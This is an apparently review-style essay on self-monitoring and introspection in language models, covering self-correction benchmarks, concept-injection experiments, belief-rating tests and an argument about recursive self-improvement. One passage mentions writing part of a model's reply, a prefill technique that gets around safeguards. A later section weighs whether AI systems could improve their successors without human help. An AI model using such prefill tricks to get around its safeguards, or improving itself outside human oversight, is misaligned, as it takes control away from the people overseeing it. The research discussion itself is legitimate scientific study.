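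The second method does for a language model what Seli thought awareness does for people who are stuck on a problem. It responds to a repeating pattern, so a machine can do this job without representing itself as a thinker, though a person might still need awareness to do it.

Models make less use of such signals on their own. Liu and colleagues report that a model's internal activity often contains information about how hard a task will be, but that the model does not adjust its behaviour to match. Researchers can sometimes extract this kind of information and use a process outside the model to decide when the model should call on an external tool.

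Training may help models use self-monitoring. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained reasoning models to predict facts about their upcoming answers, such as how often they would succeed and how long their solutions would be. The models became more accurate, including on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Phua's simulated agents may have benefited from their training in a similar way.

Kawato and Cortese proposed in 2021 that metacognition could help AI learn from few examples. In their model, many small modules each predict some part of the world, and a "responsibility signal" determines which of them act and learn. A module gets more responsibility when it accurately predicts both its part of the world and reward. Kawato and Cortese link this signal to consciousness, but it only has to measure error to guide learning.

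### A second look at the answer

A model can avoid mistakes by withholding an answer and save computation by stopping early, but correcting an answer would improve first-order performance itself. In an early study from 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback.

More recent models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers with no new information. One task was to find values of "true" and "false" that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check one clause at a time. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table gives percentages of all questions.

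| Model | Formulas: first → revised | Exam: first → revised | Exam: wrong made right | Exam: right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

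On the formulas, all five models improved, and they changed at most 2.1% of their answers from right to wrong. On the exam, they did this much more often. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the original 13.5 percentage points). Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change. A model that could reliably detect its own errors would have kept most of its right answers.

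Revision can also become nearly automatic. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. According to *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), longer self-correction in small models is associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point, though harder questions could cause both.

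Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers only with the first attempts. They did not test whether the models would have improved as much by spending the same extra effort on solving the problem again from scratch, so some of the improvement may not have come from reviewing an earlier answer.

The largest gains also don't seem to depend on self-awareness. To repair a solution to a formula, a model needs to detect that a particular clause is false, which is a fact about the formula, and it could find the same mistake in someone else's solution. In another reasoning test, revision generally helped more on the parts where answers were easier to verify, although Stav and colleagues used other language models to judge how easy that was.

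### Noticing a planted concept

Some researchers have looked for something closer to awareness of one's own states. When a model says it is uncertain or thinking about bread, it may only be repeating the kind of thing people write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the internal activity of several models built by Anthropic to see whether their reports about themselves would change too.

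Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept, such as "bread", by recording a model's activity just before it answered a request to write about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a "thought" might be injected into its activity, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

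Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. It never reported one in 100 trials with no injection. The injected patterns did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so its correct reports did not come from a general tendency to say yes.

Lindsey's definition of introspection requires more than a causal link between a state and a report. The model must also represent its own state before reporting it, and Lindsey notes that others have called such a representation a higher-order thought. If researchers stimulated a model to say "love" just as it was completing the sentence "I am thinking about…", the stimulation would cause a true report, but the model might not have represented its own thought before producing the word. The yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence of such a representation,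 because the model has to do more than produce the word it is inclined to produce. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show the representation directly.

The model might instead have something like an alarm that registers unusual activity without representing what the model is thinking. Several results fit this suggestion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, in other models, detecting an injection and identifying the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large models and reached the conclusion in its title. When Lindsey injected random patterns at a higher strength than usual, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought on 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern.

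An alarm of this kind could be very useful, for example in detecting interference, but it would not amount to a higher-order thought about bread. Similarly, a driver who hears a strange noise from the engine may not know which part is making it. When a model names the right concept, it does have some access to the content. Some of these abilities may also be stronger than they appear. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing models' tendency to refuse requests improved detection by 53%, and a small trained adjustment improved it by 75%, with few additional false alarms.

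Reporting a planted concept doesn't help a model with its ordinary work, but another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a practical use. Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply, a common way to bypass its safeguards. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the inserted answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect.

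So the model was relying partly on its earlier activity, not only on whether the word suited the conversation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports that models can detect concepts that researchers had planted earlier and stopped adding by the time the models answered.

Of the possible gains from monitoring, this one makes the strongest case for a representation of the model's own state, because the useful fact, as in Jacoby's task, is about whoever is doing the task, here whether the model had been about to say "bread". Rosenthal could reply that the model need only compare the word with its earlier activity and register a mismatch. That would be enough for the model to reject the word, though not to say that it hadn't meant it. But nobody has shown that being able to say so makes the model any better at resisting such tricks.

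### Rating one's own beliefs

The checklist for consciousness in AI by Butlin, Long and colleagues includes acting on beliefs and revising them in light of self-monitoring. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B for this by giving them questions with misleading claims attached. For instance, they might tell a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital of France.

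They treated "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and measured how strongly each was present while the model reasoned. They copied the model's internal activity at many points into a separate run in which the model had to describe what that activity represented. The more often the descriptions mentioned Paris, the more dominant they took that belief to be. Strengthening the weaker belief moved the model towards the corresponding answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But they counted any shift in the relative strength of the two answers as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

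In the monitoring test, each model was given 30 questions with labels for whether a belief's dominance had been low, medium or high, but no explanation of what the labels meant. It then had to label new questions, for which chance accuracy was 33%. Gemma got 42–48% right on factual questions and 39–43% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Llama got 46–54% on factual questions but only 34–35% on the pronoun sentences.

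The models might have learned which kinds of question went with each label. To rule this out, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the text unchanged and added activity representing the false answer. Gemma then rated the false belief's dominance as high on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%, so its ratings depended on its internal activity. But adding activity that represents New York may have a similar effect to putting the words "New York" in the question, so the model may still have been rating the question as it now represented it rather than its own belief.

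They also leave open how monitoring would change a model's beliefs, although the checklist item requires this. Their evidence that beliefs influence answers comes from one set of experiments, and their evidence that models can rate those beliefs comes from another. Neither set shows that a model answers better because it can rate its beliefs.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Self-monitoring would matter much more if AI systems needed it to improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make improvements, so each round may help with the next. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system can sustain this without human help only if it can introspect, by which they mean simulate its own operation.

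The idea of a complexity threshold comes from John von Neumann, who began thinking in the 1940s about machines that build copies of themselves. He held that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design had a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, and a controller that runs both. If the blueprint describes all three parts, the machine can build another machine like itself and give it a copy of the blueprint.

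Zhang and colleagues use simulation instead of building, relying on a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Suppose *f* is a procedure that takes any program's code and always outputs a program's code. The theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In effect, *e* can use its own code. Let *f* simulate a program for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified program. The theorem implies that some program does all this to itself. If the modified program can do the same, the process can continue.

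Their case about current models comes to roughly this:

1. To be able to change any part of itself without outside help, a system needs a complete description of itself that it can read and use.
2. Sustained recursive self-improvement without human help requires the ability to change any part of oneself in this way.
3. There is no good evidence that current language models have such a description, which would have to cover the billions of numerical weights that determine what they do.
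4. So there is no good evidence that current language models can sustain recursive self-improvement without human help.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the first premise for finite, self-contained programs. The second premise is much more doubtful. Engineers improve language models by changing the data or the training method, testing the result and keeping what works, without needing a description of what every weight does. An AI system that took over this work could improve its successors in the same way, and would know about them from the outside, as the engineers do. It could also get feedback without a human, for example by running a program to see whether it works, so depending on outside tests doesn't have to mean depending on people.

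The evidence Zhang and colleagues give that current systems have hit a barrier also has other explanations. They mention that models' attempts to refine their own answers often stop helping after a few rounds, but the results of Stav and colleagues suggest that this depends a good deal on whether the model can check its answers. Zhang and colleagues also mention that models deteriorate when trained on too much AI-generated text, but accept that this would happen even to a system with a perfect model of itself.

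A complete self-description would also not be enough to determine which changes a system should make. Rice's theorem, another result about computation, implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having their program judge only what happens within a limited simulation. The program still needs a good standard for judging, and they say that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

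They think higher-order thought theory describes a structure "formally close" to introspection in their sense, but the two are quite different. A short program can print its own code without monitoring anything. A woman with a complete map of her own brain might be able to plan surgery on it, but studying the map would not make her headache conscious, because she would only be consciously inferring that she had one.
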